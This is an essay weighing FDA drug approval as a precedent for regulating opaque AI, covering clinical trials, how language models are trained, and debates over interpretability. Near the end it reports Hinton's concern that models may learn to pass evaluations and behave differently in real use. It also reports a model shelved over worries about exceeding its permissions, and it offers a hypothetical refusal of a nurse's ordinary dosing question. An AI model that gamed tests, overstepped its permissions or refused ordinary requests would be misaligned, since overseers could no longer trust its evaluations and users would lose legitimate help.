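# Drug approval as a precedent for regulating AI systems nobody fully understands

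## How a drug reaches the market, and why AI is called opaque

Under approval regulation, a firm must test a product, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may sell it. Medicines are the standard case. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates them in the United States, and dozens of national and regional agencies do the same elsewhere, including the European Medicines Agency (EMA).

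Several researchers, companies and campaign groups have proposed something similar for artificial intelligence. At a US congressional hearing in 2023, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, listed "an FDA-like regulatory regime for AI" among the safeguards he wanted. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites Marcus alongside proposals to require licences for developing AI models, releasing them, or running large datacentres.

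Drug approval is an appealing precedent partly because doctors already prescribe some medicines whose mechanism of action (the chain of causes by which a drug produces its effect in the body) is only partly known. They do so because trials have shown what those medicines do. Nobody fully understands the most capable AI models either, so perhaps tests could similarly give people grounds to trust them. Whether that follows depends on what drug trials involve and on what exactly people do not understand about AI models.

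### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company developing a new pill for heart failure, a condition in which the heart pumps too weakly, might start with a molecule and some reason to think it will help. Getting a drug from idea to pharmacy usually takes 10 to 15 years, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*.

Before any person takes a drug, the company tests it on cells and animals to learn whether it can cause serious harm, and at what dose. FDA's *Step 2*, part of the agency's guide for patients, explains that these studies are usually small but must provide detailed information on dosing and toxicity. Many projects end at this stage without any action by a regulator. If the animals' livers fail at doses close to the useful one, for example, the company will probably drop the drug on its own.

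If the results look tolerable, the company must file an Investigational New Drug application for permission to test the drug in people. The application contains the animal data, manufacturing details, the trial plan and anything already known from human use. The agency's reviewers have 30 days to respond, according to the FDA's *Step 3*. They can let the trial begin or impose a clinical hold, which delays or stops it. Grounds for a hold include unreasonable risk to the participants, unqualified investigators and too little information about the risks. Holds are rare, and reviewers more often send comments meant to improve the trial.

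Phase I tests the drug on 20 to 100 people over several months. They are usually healthy volunteers, though trials of cancer drugs enroll cancer patients from the start. Researchers study how much of the drug the body can tolerate and which side effects appear as the dose rises. A bad enough reaction ends the testing. About 70% of drugs go on to Phase II.

In Phase II, the company gives the pill to up to several hundred people with heart failure, for anywhere from a few months to two years. The trial provides the first real evidence of whether the drug has any effect, along with more data on side effects, but it is too small to show that patients benefit. The company mainly uses the results to design the larger trial that comes next, choosing the dose, the patients and what to measure. About a third of drugs get past Phase II.

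Phase III involves 300 to 3,000 patients and lasts one to four years. It normally includes the pivotal trial, whose result the approval decision depends on. The company chooses an endpoint, the outcome the trial will measure, such as death within a year for heart failure. It could instead propose a surrogate endpoint, a quicker measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters, such as the level of a substance in the blood. It must then justify the substitution with evidence.

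The usual design is a randomised controlled trial. A computer randomly assigns each patient to the pill or to a comparison group, which might get a dummy pill on top of ordinary treatment. Ideally neither the patients nor their doctors know who is in which group. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should differ only because of chance and the pill, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance alone would plausibly produce. The company also has to write down its main analysis in advance, so that it cannot search the data afterwards for a flattering result.

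A well-designed trial can still go wrong in practice. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance for companies, gives the example of a blinded trial that measures how far patients can walk in six minutes. If patients can tell from a noticeable effect that they are on the drug, knowing this may change how they walk. Such a trial may provide no usable evidence that the drug works, however many people took part.

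If the pill passes, the company submits a New Drug Application, which contains everything from the animal studies to the Phase III data, plus a proposed label. FDA then judges whether this evidence is good enough, without involving new patients. It takes up to 60 days to decide whether to accept the file for review. After that, according to FDA's *Step 4*, the review team has 6 to 10 months. Physicians, statisticians and pharmacologists each examine their own part, while inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated, manipulated or withheld data. A senior official then decides. If the drug is refused, FDA may demand further studies, and the company has to work out whether the pill is still worth the money. The possibility of refusal also affects how much testing companies do beforehand. An approval covers a particular indication, which is the specific condition and patient group for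 which FDA has judged the drug. Our pill would be approved for heart failure in, say, adults, but not for migraine.

Testing continues after a drug goes on sale because, as FDA acknowledges in *Step 5*, complete information about its safety is impossible at the time of approval. Trials of a few thousand people can miss a side effect that affects one patient in fifty thousand. Phase IV trials may enrol several thousand more patients, and FDA collects reports of harm from doctors, manufacturers and the public. If a new side effect turns up, FDA can change the label or take the drug off the market.

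Most drugs never get that far. By the percentages in FDA's *Step 3*, about 700 of every 1,000 drugs that enter Phase I reach Phase II, and 230 reach Phase III. The agency says 25 to 30% of those move on, which leaves 58 to 69. A more common estimate is that about half of the drugs in Phase III fail. That would leave around 115, which fits the rule of thumb that roughly nine in ten drugs entering development never win approval. The more common estimate is probably better, because FDA's page gives no source for its percentages and is out of date on at least one other point.

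Every drug that fails in Phase III had a plausible theory behind it, acceptable animal results and two rounds of human testing that seemed encouraging. Some of these drugs turn out not to work, or to work only in a narrow group of patients, and others have a dangerous side effect.

### The legal standard and where it came from

American law developed this system in steps, two of them after disasters. Under the 1906 drug law, the government could act only once a product was on sale, and then it had to win in court. FDA describes one case over Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed sold as a treatment for diabetes. The government showed the jury death certificates of diabetics who had taken it, but the jury sided with the seller. Then in 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed 107 people, most of them children. It contained a chemical relative of antifreeze, and FDA notes that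 no law had required the manufacturer to test it for safety. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it. FDA's power was still fairly weak, because an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency stepped in.

The second disaster was thalidomide, a sleeping pill that caused birth defects in thousands of babies in Western Europe. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at FDA, had kept it off the American market, and in 1962 news coverage of her role built support for a stricter law. The amendments of that year required companies to prove that their drugs worked. They also required FDA to decide on each application, rather than letting a drug be approved by default if the agency did not respond. FDA had already linked effectiveness to safety in 1955, when it refused a cancer drug, Hepasyn, on the reasoning that an ineffective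 drug for a serious disease is not safe when useful treatments exist.

The resulting standard is "substantial evidence" of effectiveness. The statute defines this as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has the effect its maker claims, under the conditions of use on its label. FDA judges safety separately. Because all drugs have adverse effects, it considers whether the benefits outweigh the risks for the labeled use. The statutory definition does not require a company to explain how its drug works.

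For decades, FDA required two trials by default as "substantial evidence". FDA's *Step 3* still lists two, but the policy has changed. In February, Prasad and Makary (2026) announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that the new default would be one adequate and well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence. Makary was then FDA's commissioner, and Prasad ran its centre for biological products. Confirmatory evidence can include trials in a related disease, data on similar drugs, animal studies or knowledge of the mechanism. FDA issued draft guidance in June. The guidance is not binding, and a trade column of 3 December, Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, still describes it as a draft.

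The statute has not changed. Congress has allowed approval on one trial plus confirmatory evidence since 1997, and practice had been moving toward single trials for years. BioPharma Dive reports that more than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 reached the market on a single pivotal trial. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), the new default may shift the burden onto FDA to justify asking for a second trial. FDA can still ask for one, for instance when the first trial left out age groups that will take the drug, or was too small or too short to establish safety. In September, leaders of the European Medicines Agency argued against making one trial a "rigid, default position".

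Trials commonly use a one-sided significance level of 0.025, which means that a useless drug has at most a 1 in 40 chance of looking effective by luck. If FDA requires two independent trials, that chance falls to at most 1 in 1,600. The chance that an apparently successful drug is useless also depends on how many of the drugs entering such trials work, and on the trials' power, meaning their chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose 1,000 drugs each get one trial, 100 of them work, and power is 90%. Then 90 working drugs and about 22 of the 900 useless ones will pass, so about a fifth of the successes are false. If 500 of the 1,000 work, the false share drops below 3%.

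FDA also says in its draft guidance that a single trial at the usual threshold may not be enough when the prior chance of success is low, for example because nobody understands the disease or the drug's mechanism well. A company can win approval without understanding its drug, but it may need stronger trial evidence.

### How an AI model is trained

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, runs a very long calculation. It turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them together with billions of other numbers called weights, and produces a probability for every word (strictly, every fragment of a word) that might come next. To write a reply, the system picks a word using those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

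Everything the model can do depends on its weights, which no engineer sets by hand. They begin as random numbers. The training program then takes a sentence from a huge collection of text, such as "She swallowed the tablet with a glass of water", hides the last word and has the model predict it. An untrained model might give "water" a probability of 1 in 50,000. The program then calculates a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the right word, which here is about 10.8. If the model had given "water" a probability of 1 in 2, the penalty would have been about 0.7.

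Next the program works out, for every single weight, whether nudging it up would raise or lower the penalty, and how steeply. It then changes them all slightly in the helpful direction:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the penalty)

One such step barely improves the model. Developers repeat it over trillions of words, and the model gradually gets good at predicting all kinds of text, which requires learning a lot of grammar, facts and reasoning.

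A further stage turns this text predictor into an assistant. The model produces answers, and people or other programs grade them, for some tasks by running code or comparing a sum with the right answer. The training program then adjusts the weights again to make highly graded answers more likely. The engineers choose the layout of the calculation, the training text and the grading, but they do not write rules for what to say about tax law or when to refuse a request. The model's behavior in such cases comes from the adjustments, and its developers discover it largely by trying the model out.

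### Why its builders cannot explain it

An AI system is called opaque when its builders cannot explain in detail why it produces a given output. Opacity is different from secrecy. A company may keep its model's weights from the public, but its own engineers can print every weight, record every intermediate result and repeat the calculation exactly. They can observe their system far more closely than a pharmacologist can observe a drug in a patient's liver.

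Suppose a model refuses to answer a nurse's ordinary question about morphine doses. The engineers can produce a complete and correct record of the billions of multiplications that led to the refusal. But no line of it is labelled "morphine" or "looks like a drug abuser", and nothing in it separates the steps that mattered from those that made no difference. The engineers want an account short enough to understand and good enough to predict what the model will do with the next nurse, and the record doesn't provide one.

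A model's size is only part of why it is hard to understand. Nothing in training requires an idea to be stored in one place. A single fact or habit is typically spread over a great many weights, and each weight contributes to many unrelated facts and habits, so reading the weights one at a time does not explain the model. Repeating the training from different random numbers produces a model with different weights that may behave much the same. Asking a model why it refused a request is of limited help, because its answer is more text from the same calculation and may not match what caused the refusal.

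Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, and it has made some progress. Researchers can find patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to recognisable concepts, and in some cases they can change the output as expected by strengthening or suppressing a pattern. Opacity is therefore a matter of degree, but nobody is close to fully explaining a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

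Carpenter and Ezell list general-purpose functionality first among the usual traits of frontier AI. People can use a general-purpose AI system for many different tasks, most of which its developer did not fix in advance. The same weights can draft a letter of complaint, debug software, translate a contract or discuss a rash, depending on what the user types. This generality comes fairly directly from the training, because a model that has learned to continue nearly any text has learned something about nearly any subject.

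Opacity and generality are separate properties. A neural network that only examines photographs of the retina for signs of diabetic eye disease may be just as hard to explain as a chatbot. But it has a defined use, much like a drug's indication, so a trial could specify in advance the patients, what counts as a correct diagnosis and the acceptable error rate. A chatbot's developer could not list everything people will use it for.

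## The argument that testing can stand in for understanding

Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone could explain how it relieves pain. The argument that testing could justify the same trust in AI has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Society accepts many drugs whose mechanism of action nobody knows.
2. It accepts them because staged tests of what they do give enough assurance.
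3. Developers and regulators can run such tests on AI systems.
4. Therefore the opacity of an AI system is not, on its own, a special reason for alarm or for a ban.

The first premise is true, and hardly anyone disputes it. Ouyang (2024) asks in *What to do about AI in health?* whether the FDA should require a full explanation of a safe and effective medical AI model when it does not require one for drugs.

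The second premise offers a reason why people accept drugs and also claims that they are right to. Regulators know a good deal about a drug besides its trial results, such as its chemical structure and how the body breaks it down. If they rely heavily on that knowledge, trials alone give less assurance than they seem to. Trials also can't protect people unless someone can keep a failed product off the market.

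The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which combines several questions. What would the approved product be, given that a chatbot has no fixed use? Are AI developers' tests anything like randomised trials? How many tests would it take to rule out a disaster that happens once in a million uses? Will a model behave in ordinary use as it did in testing? And can a developer release it gradually, watch for harm and withdraw it?

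Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion is fairly modest. A model might still be alarming for another reason, such as its ability to break into computer systems. And being able to test a model is not reassuring if nobody has tested it.

### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

Philosophers of medicine have developed the argument most carefully, mainly for software that makes diagnoses and predictions. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, calls their position reliabilism and describes its rationale as a consistency argument, which holds that doctors and regulators should judge a machine-learning model by the same standards of evidence as any other medical intervention. If they accept a drug without knowing how it works, once they know that it is reliable and helps patients, they should accept a model on the same terms.

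Doctors have used many drugs without knowing how they work. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane did not show until 1971 that it blocks the production of prostaglandins, chemicals involved in pain and inflammation. Psychiatrists have used lithium to steady patients' moods for more than half a century and still do not know for certain why it works.

Aspirin supports the first premise better than the second. It went on sale before Phase III trials or FDA approval existed, so people came to trust it through decades of use. Lithium fits the second premise better, because psychiatrists had run controlled trials of it before the FDA approved it in 1970. Modern antidepressants such as Prozac fit better still, since they went through the full process of staged trials and approval.

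Reliabilists also point to cases where doctors relied on an explanation that turned out to be wrong. From the late nineteenth century, surgeons treated breast cancer with the radical mastectomy, which removed the whole breast, the chest muscles beneath it and the nearby lymph nodes. They reasoned that the cancer spread outwards from the tumour, so cutting out more tissue should leave less cancer behind. When researchers finally compared radical mastectomy with less extensive surgery in randomised trials, they found that women lived just as long after the smaller operations.

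In the 1980s and 1990s, oncologists gave women with advanced breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy on the theory that a bigger dose would kill more of the cancer. Such doses destroy bone marrow, so doctors removed some of each patient's marrow beforehand and returned it afterwards. Thousands of women had this treatment before trials showed that patients who received it lived no longer than those on ordinary chemotherapy. In a large American trial, researchers gave people at high risk of lung cancer high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, hoping to prevent the disease. They stopped the trial early because these people were getting lung cancer, and dying, more often than the comparison group.

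These cases show that a convincing explanation is no substitute for a trial. The doctors in each case had a wrong theory, so the cases don't show that understanding is worthless. But the doctors could not tell that their theory was wrong until the results came in, and explanations of AI have the same problem. One popular technique highlights the parts of a medical image that supposedly led a model to its diagnosis. Grote cites research in which such explanations proved easy to fool in basic sanity checks.

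Reliabilists accept that explanation matters in some fields. A structural engineer can calculate what load a bridge will bear from the known properties of steel and soil, so it is reasonable to ask for the calculation. Medicine has no theory of the body as complete as that. A doctor who adjusts a treatment to a patient's age, sex and other illnesses often goes beyond what trials have established, and the reason the doctor gives afterwards may not be the real reason for the decision. A hospital that rejects an opaque model will therefore often rely instead on human judgement that is also opaque and is harder to test.

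Insisting on an explanation can also lead to more deaths. Suppose an opaque model misses 5% of cancers and an explainable one misses 10%. A screening programme that chose the explainable model would miss 500 more of every 10,000 people with cancer.

### Only for the tasks that someone has tested

The reliabilist defence of opaque models is demanding because it justifies doctors in using such a model only for the specific tasks on which someone has shown it to be accurate and reliable.

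Well before a medical model reaches a hospital, its developers should use data that suit the decision it is meant to support and name its approved uses, as a drug's label names its indications. Regulators should discourage other likely uses. During development, the developers should look for circumstances in which the model becomes inaccurate, and check it on several data sets that reflect the variety of places where doctors will use it. Researchers should then compare it with current practice in a trial that follows patients forward in time and measures an outcome that matters to their health. Where people already do the same task, the researchers should measure their accuracy too. A hospital that adopts the model should keep auditing it as patients and practices change.

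A well-known case shows why the exact task matters. Researchers trained a neural network on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than others. Asthmatics in the records did die less often, because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them. The rating was correct as a forecast of who would die under existing care, but using it to decide who could safely go home could have killed people.

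A reliabilist would say the mistake was using the model to answer a question on which nobody had validated it. Defenders of interpretability can reply that testing the network on more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because the link between asthma and survival would have improved its score. The researchers became suspicious because a simpler model, trained on the same data, contained the link as a readable rule. A trial could also have exposed the problem, but only if doctors had acted on the network's advice and someone had counted the deaths, so reading a rule is preferable when it is enough to find the problem.

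An opaque system with a narrow task can meet the reliabilist condition. In 2018, FDA authorized the first autonomous system for detecting diabetic eye disease after a pivotal trial with about 900 patients in primary care clinics. But even for medical software, a legal route to market doesn't guarantee that the tests suit the product. Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, argues that FDA is judging neural networks with billions of weights through pathways designed for catheters and leg braces, and that the resulting system fails to account for AI's particular risks.

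A general-purpose chatbot is much further from meeting the condition. A trial showing that it summarised discharge letters accurately would give a hospital good grounds to use it for that task. A nurse would learn little from the trial about its advice on morphine doses, and a bank would learn nothing about the code it writes. The developer could meet the condition by blocking all but the few uses that had been tested, but it would then no longer be selling a general-purpose system.

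The most careful version of the argument supports using opaque AI for defined tasks, but not releasing it for whatever people want to do with it. Extending the argument that far requires assuming that good results on a sample of tasks predict good results on the rest. The FDA does not make this assumption about drugs, which it approves one indication at a time.

### Replies in defence of interpretability

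Grote agrees that medicine is full of things its practitioners can't explain. Few doctors could say how an ultrasound machine works, for example. He therefore asks when opacity interferes with what people are trying to do, and he finds two main cases in medicine.

One difficulty with testing is making sure that a model works outside the conditions in which its developers trained it. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee studied models that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays. The models were highly accurate, but many of them relied on text printed on the image, its edges or the position of the patient's shoulders instead of signs of disease in the lungs. A model with excellent test scores could therefore give wrong diagnoses at a hospital that labels its images differently or uses another camera.

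Grote thinks the consistency argument fails here. A randomised drug trial supports a claim about cause and effect, and he holds that such claims carry over to new settings much better than claims about a model's accuracy. This seems plausible, because a heart drug acts on the human body, which varies less between hospitals than the cameras and labelling habits that affect a model's accuracy.

A reliabilist can reply that the condition already calls for testing on varied data. Grote grants that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work well in new places. Developers could instead train on more varied data or remove the misleading clues. He doubts either would be enough in medicine, because privacy rules limit data sharing and there are too many possible clues to remove. Understanding a model would help here mainly by showing its developers what to test next, and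 they would still have to run the tests.

Grote's other case is the doctor who has to decide whether to follow a model's advice. Drugs don't really pose this problem, because a tablet acts on the patient directly, whereas a diagnostic model offers an opinion that the doctor can accept or reject. Knowing that the model is right 95% of the time does not help the doctor spot the other 5%. Grote cites many studies in which faulty algorithmic diagnoses misled clinicians, and notes that junior doctors tend to defer to the model. Researchers could measure this effect too, by testing doctors and the model together in a trial. That would show whether patients do better overall, but it would not help a doctor who disagrees with the model about a particular patient.

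He prefers models that are interpretable by design. His main example is a neural network for breast X-rays that uses a version of radiologists' reasoning from earlier cases. He defends this approach only conditionally, and concedes that very simple models may not be feasible for such work. The approach doesn't help much with frontier models, because the companies that build them don't design them to be interpretable.

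Another objection is that doctors owe their patients an explanation. Someone with a frightening diagnosis may want to know how the doctor reached it. Someone choosing between surgery and chemotherapy needs reasons to weigh a longer life against more suffering, and may give up on a treatment with bad side effects if nobody can say why it is worth enduring. A doctor who relays an opaque model's output can tell these patients only that the model is usually right.

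Psychiatrists can't explain how lithium steadies mood, but they can explain why they prescribe it to a particular patient. They can tell the patient which episodes point to bipolar disorder, and that in trials people with the disorder relapsed less often on lithium. When an opaque model recommends lithium, the psychiatrist may not know which facts about the patient led to the recommendation, and in that case can't check whether those facts are correct or relevant.

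A reliabilist can answer that many patients would prefer more accurate advice to better explained advice. The objection also mostly doesn't apply to two uses of opaque models. A desperately ill patient may have so much to gain that the missing explanation matters little, and a doctor can use a model to double-check a conclusion they can confirm independently.

### What FDA officials accept

FDA officials have themselves compared AI to drugs. In April 2024 Robert Califf, then the agency's commissioner, told Congress that regulators don't have to know how AI works in medicine but must make very sure that it works, according to Pink Sheet's *The Aspirin Test For AI?*.

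His colleagues went into more detail at a meeting described in Pink Sheet's *AI And The 'Black Box' Problem*. The meeting was about AI in drug development, where the AI model is a tool and the drug is still the product. A company might use a model to analyse its data, and FDA must then decide how far to trust the output. Tala Fakhouri, of the agency's drug centre, said that a model need not be explainable, though FDA might ask more questions depending on its use and the risk. The agency cares more about what data the company trained the model on and why it chose that method.

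Another official compared such models to SSRIs, a common class of antidepressants. Researchers know that these drugs block the reabsorption of serotonin, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells, but the official said "we have no clue" how this relieves depression. She used the example to argue that understanding comes in degrees, and that people don't typically work with models they don't understand at all.

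Hussein Ezzeldin, of FDA's biologics centre, said it would be "a hard pill to swallow" if a company's only evidence were a model he did not understand. He would be more open to such a model if other evidence supported its findings, and he counted agreement between a model's output and existing data as a kind of validation. Hilary Marston, the agency's chief medical officer, was warier. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Opinions Vary On AI's Black Box Issues. Will Uncertainty Follow?* reports her concern that a black box could cause problems because reviewers like to redo the analyses in an application.

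These officials will accept an unexplained model when they can check its answers against something else. Checking is fairly easy when a model predicts blood test results that a laboratory can measure, but harder when the consequences of its advice take years to appear or no available expert can judge its work.

### One precedent, two camps

Outside medicine, people cite drugs both to calm fears about opacity and to demand a strict approval process before release. Scherer (2017) does some of both in *On AI, Prescription Drugs, and Managing the Risks*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from advanced technology. He notes that Edward Jenner developed a smallpox vaccine in the 1790s, before anyone had discovered viruses and when the leading theory blamed disease on foul-smelling fumes. Scherer concludes that banning opaque AI would be unwise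 even if nobody could ever understand how it works.

But he adds that society tolerates poorly understood drugs because companies must test them thoroughly first, and that developers should test opaque AI rigorously before selling it. He thinks testing will very likely reveal any hidden danger in a drug before it goes on sale. That is too optimistic, since trials can miss rare side effects. He also doubts that an FDA-style regime would be practical or effective for AI, and expects courts to push companies towards more testing instead. He warns that the expense would favour the largest technology companies, as it has favoured large drug makers.

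Véliz (2021), in *We Should Test AI the Way the FDA Tests Medicines*, more firmly favours requiring approval before use. She is concerned about software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a prison sentence. Such software can make its own predictions come true. If every employer uses an algorithm that rates someone as a bad worker, that person's unemployment will seem to confirm the rating. She also cites an algorithm that falsely accused 34,000 unemployed people in Michigan of fraud.

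Véliz proposes randomised trials, perhaps overseen by an agency like the FDA. To test a hiring algorithm, researchers would randomly divide job applicants into two groups and have the algorithm score everyone. Its scores would decide who got hired in one group, and people would decide in the other. If applicants with poor scores did well in jobs that people had given them, that would be good evidence that the algorithm was faulty.

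She also hopes that such trials would reveal whether an algorithm relies on real causes or mere correlations, but they could do so only indirectly. A firm might learn from a trial that using the algorithm leads to better hires without learning why. Her proposal also depends on the software having a defined job, so it faces the same difficulty with chatbots as the reliabilist argument.

On a podcast released on 6 October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called for an FDA-style approval system for AI products in general (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *"AI教父"辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), Hinton said that convincing the FDA to approve a drug takes a lot of work and something like a billion dollars, and that AI should face at least that requirement. He guessed that things might get far worse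 within a year or two, but stressed that this was speculation.

IT之家 reports as background that OpenAI shelved its latest model after testing, because of concerns about whether it followed users' instructions and stayed within its permissions. Testing can evidently reveal serious faults in a model that nobody fully understands. But OpenAI made that decision itself, and under the system Hinton proposes, the company would also have to satisfy a regulator.

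Hinton does not want to stop AI. According to a longer Chinese account of the interview, 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he called the choice between racing ahead and halting unrealistic, and said regulation is more like a steering wheel than brakes. He also worries that a capable model might learn during training how to pass evaluations, and might behave more safely in tests than in real use.

If models do that, the third premise is doubtful, and the drug precedent can't show that opacity is nothing to fear, because good test results would no longer be reassuring. The precedent can still support requiring approval before release, since a developer who can't prove safety doesn't get approval. But that requirement would then effectively ban the models in question, which Hinton doesn't want, and the ban would last until researchers either devised tests that a model couldn't game or learned enough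 about its workings to judge it in some other way.

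## What drug regulators know besides trial results

When doctors say a drug's mechanism is unknown, they usually mean that nobody can explain how the drug's action in the body relieves the illness. The drug's maker still knows exactly which molecule is in the tablet, how long it stays in the blood and which organs it harmed in animals. If regulators rely heavily on such knowledge, an AI model that passed equally good tests would still deserve less trust than the drug.

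### What an application contains

Chemists establish a drug's structure, down to the position of each atom. Some groups of atoms tend to damage DNA, and a toxicologist who spots one can ask for tests of cancer risk before anyone takes the drug. The structure also shows whether the drug closely resembles others, whose side effects doctors may have observed for decades.

The company must also show that it can make the same substance every time, because otherwise a trial would be evidence only about the batches the patients took. Under international guidelines, it generally has to identify any impurity that makes up more than about 0.1% of the drug. These checks sometimes fail. In 2018, companies recalled several versions of valsartan, a common blood pressure drug, because a changed manufacturing process had been leaving a probable carcinogen in the tablets for years.

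In early trials, researchers measure how fast the drug enters the blood and how fast the body removes it. If half of it disappears every six hours, a patient who reacts badly can stop taking it and expect only a sixteenth to be left a day later. Researchers also find out whether the liver or the kidneys remove most of the drug, and which enzymes break it down. Doctors then know which patients may need a smaller dose and which other medicines could interfere with the drug's removal.

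The effect of many drugs depends on their concentration in the blood roughly as follows:

effect = maximum effect × concentration / (concentration + C)

C is the concentration that produces half the drug's maximum effect. At four times C the drug produces 80% of that maximum, and at eight times C about 89%. Because the curve is smooth, researchers who have tested 10 mg and 40 mg can be fairly confident about the effect of 20 mg. They can also see where a higher dose would add side effects but little benefit.

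Animal studies show which organs the drug damages first. Toxicologists normally use two species, one of them not a rodent. They find the highest dose that does no visible harm, convert it to a human equivalent and start the first volunteers at a tenth of that or less. Animal studies miss some harms to people. In 2000, Harry Olson and colleagues reviewed 150 drugs that had proved toxic to people and found that animal studies had shown a matching problem for 71% of the harms.

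Researchers also use animal results to decide what to watch for in people, and they already have a good idea of where to look. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the ways a drug could cause harm are infinite in theory but usually manageable in practice. Their example is the liver, which has to break down many drugs. Damaged liver cells leak enzymes into the blood, and a badly damaged liver stops clearing bilirubin, the yellow pigment that causes jaundice. The liver specialist Hyman Zimmerman observed that among patients in whom a drug causes both problems, at least one in ten dies or needs a transplant. FDA reviewers now look for such patients in every large trial, and call the pattern Hy's law after him.

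Suppose that 2 of 2,500 trial patients, or 1 in 1,250, show this pattern and nothing else explains it. Reviewers should then expect the drug to cause liver failure in about 1 patient in 12,500, even though nobody in the trial had it. Such a warning helps only if someone acts on it. About 2,500 people took the diabetes drug troglitazone in its trials, and two developed jaundice. The FDA approved it in 1997, and its maker withdrew it in 2000 after dozens of patients had died of liver failure.

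### Six volunteers in London

This background knowledge failed most famously in March 2006, at a research unit in Northwick Park Hospital, London. The German company TeGenero was developing TGN1412, an antibody meant to treat leukaemia and rheumatoid arthritis. It attached to CD28, a receptor on the immune system's T cells, and switched the cells on. TeGenero hoped the drug would mainly multiply the T cells that calm inflammation.

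Monkeys had tolerated 50 mg of TeGenero's antibody per kilogram of body weight. The equivalent human dose was about 16 mg per kilogram, and a tenth of that would have been 1.6 mg. TeGenero chose 0.1 mg, one five-hundredth of the monkeys' dose. Staff gave the antibody to six healthy men, about ten minutes apart, and a placebo to two others. Within 90 minutes the six had headaches, nausea and pain, as their T cells triggered the release of large amounts of inflammatory proteins. All six went into intensive care with failing organs. They survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

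Investigators found no contamination or dosing error. The part of CD28 that the antibody binds to is the same in humans and monkeys, so TeGenero had argued that monkeys were a good model. But researchers later found that certain memory T cells carry CD28 in humans and lose it in these monkeys, so the monkeys lacked the cells that apparently caused most of the reaction.

A British expert group led by Gordon Duff published its report that December, and the European Medicines Agency issued new guidelines in 2007. Companies had usually set the first human dose by working down from the highest dose that did not harm animals. For high-risk drugs, they now also had to estimate the lowest dose likely to have any effect in people, and start from the lower figure. This would have greatly lowered the dose in London, which was enough to occupy about 90% of the men's CD28 receptors. Researchers also had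 to wait long enough between dosing the first volunteers to see how each one reacted. When researchers in Russia tested the antibody again years later, they began at a thousandth of the London dose and did not see the reaction that had occurred there.

The makers of TGN1412 knew what the drug bound to and what it did to T cells, but not how a whole human immune system would respond. They relied on tests in monkeys to predict that. The new rules required companies to make more use of what they knew about how a drug works.

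### Whether trials are enough

Philosophers of medicine disagree about whether trials alone can establish that a treatment works. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007) that researchers need evidence both that the treatment makes a difference to the outcome and that a mechanism links the two. They need both because a correlation may come from chance or a hidden common cause, and a real mechanism may make no difference overall if another process cancels out its effect.

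Leonard Leibovici provided a good example in support of this view in 2001. He took the records of 3,393 patients who had been in hospital with bloodstream infections four to ten years earlier, divided them at random into two groups, and had someone pray for one group. The patients in that group had had shorter fevers and hospital stays, and the differences were statistically significant. The randomisation was sound, but hardly anyone concluded that prayer works backwards in time, because nobody could see how it could.

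Jeremy Howick, a critic of Russo and Williamson, argued in *Exposing the Vanities* (2011) that well-designed comparative studies are often sufficient on their own. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, for example, though scientists still argue about how they work. Howick also thinks people overrate reasoning from mechanisms, because the body is complicated and the supposed chain of causes usually has gaps. He still counts such reasoning as evidence when the chain is reasonably complete.

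Defenders of Russo and Williamson reply that the pair ask only for evidence that some mechanism exists, not for its details. But a large, careful trial that finds a big effect is itself evidence that a mechanism exists. On this reading, the two sides hardly disagree about a drug like lithium.

Howick seems to have the better case on whether a treatment worked for the people in a trial. Knowing the mechanism matters more when doctors extend the result to other people. Clopidogrel, which prevents blood clots, does nothing until liver enzymes convert it into its active form. In 2010 the FDA warned that people with two faulty copies of a particular gene convert less of it and may get less protection. A doctor could not have identified these patients from an average over thousands of people. Test results for a chatbot would have to extend much further, from the tasks tested to almost anything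 a person might type.

### Approval without a randomised trial

FDA now proposes to approve some treatments largely because it understands how they work. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, for a dangerous liver enzyme deficiency, using a gene-editing therapy designed to correct his mutation. Nobody can run a randomised trial of a therapy made for one child. That November, two of FDA's top regulators proposed a "plausible mechanism" pathway for such cases (Eglovitch 2025, *FDA leaders propose new 'plausible mechanism' pathway for bespoke medicines*).

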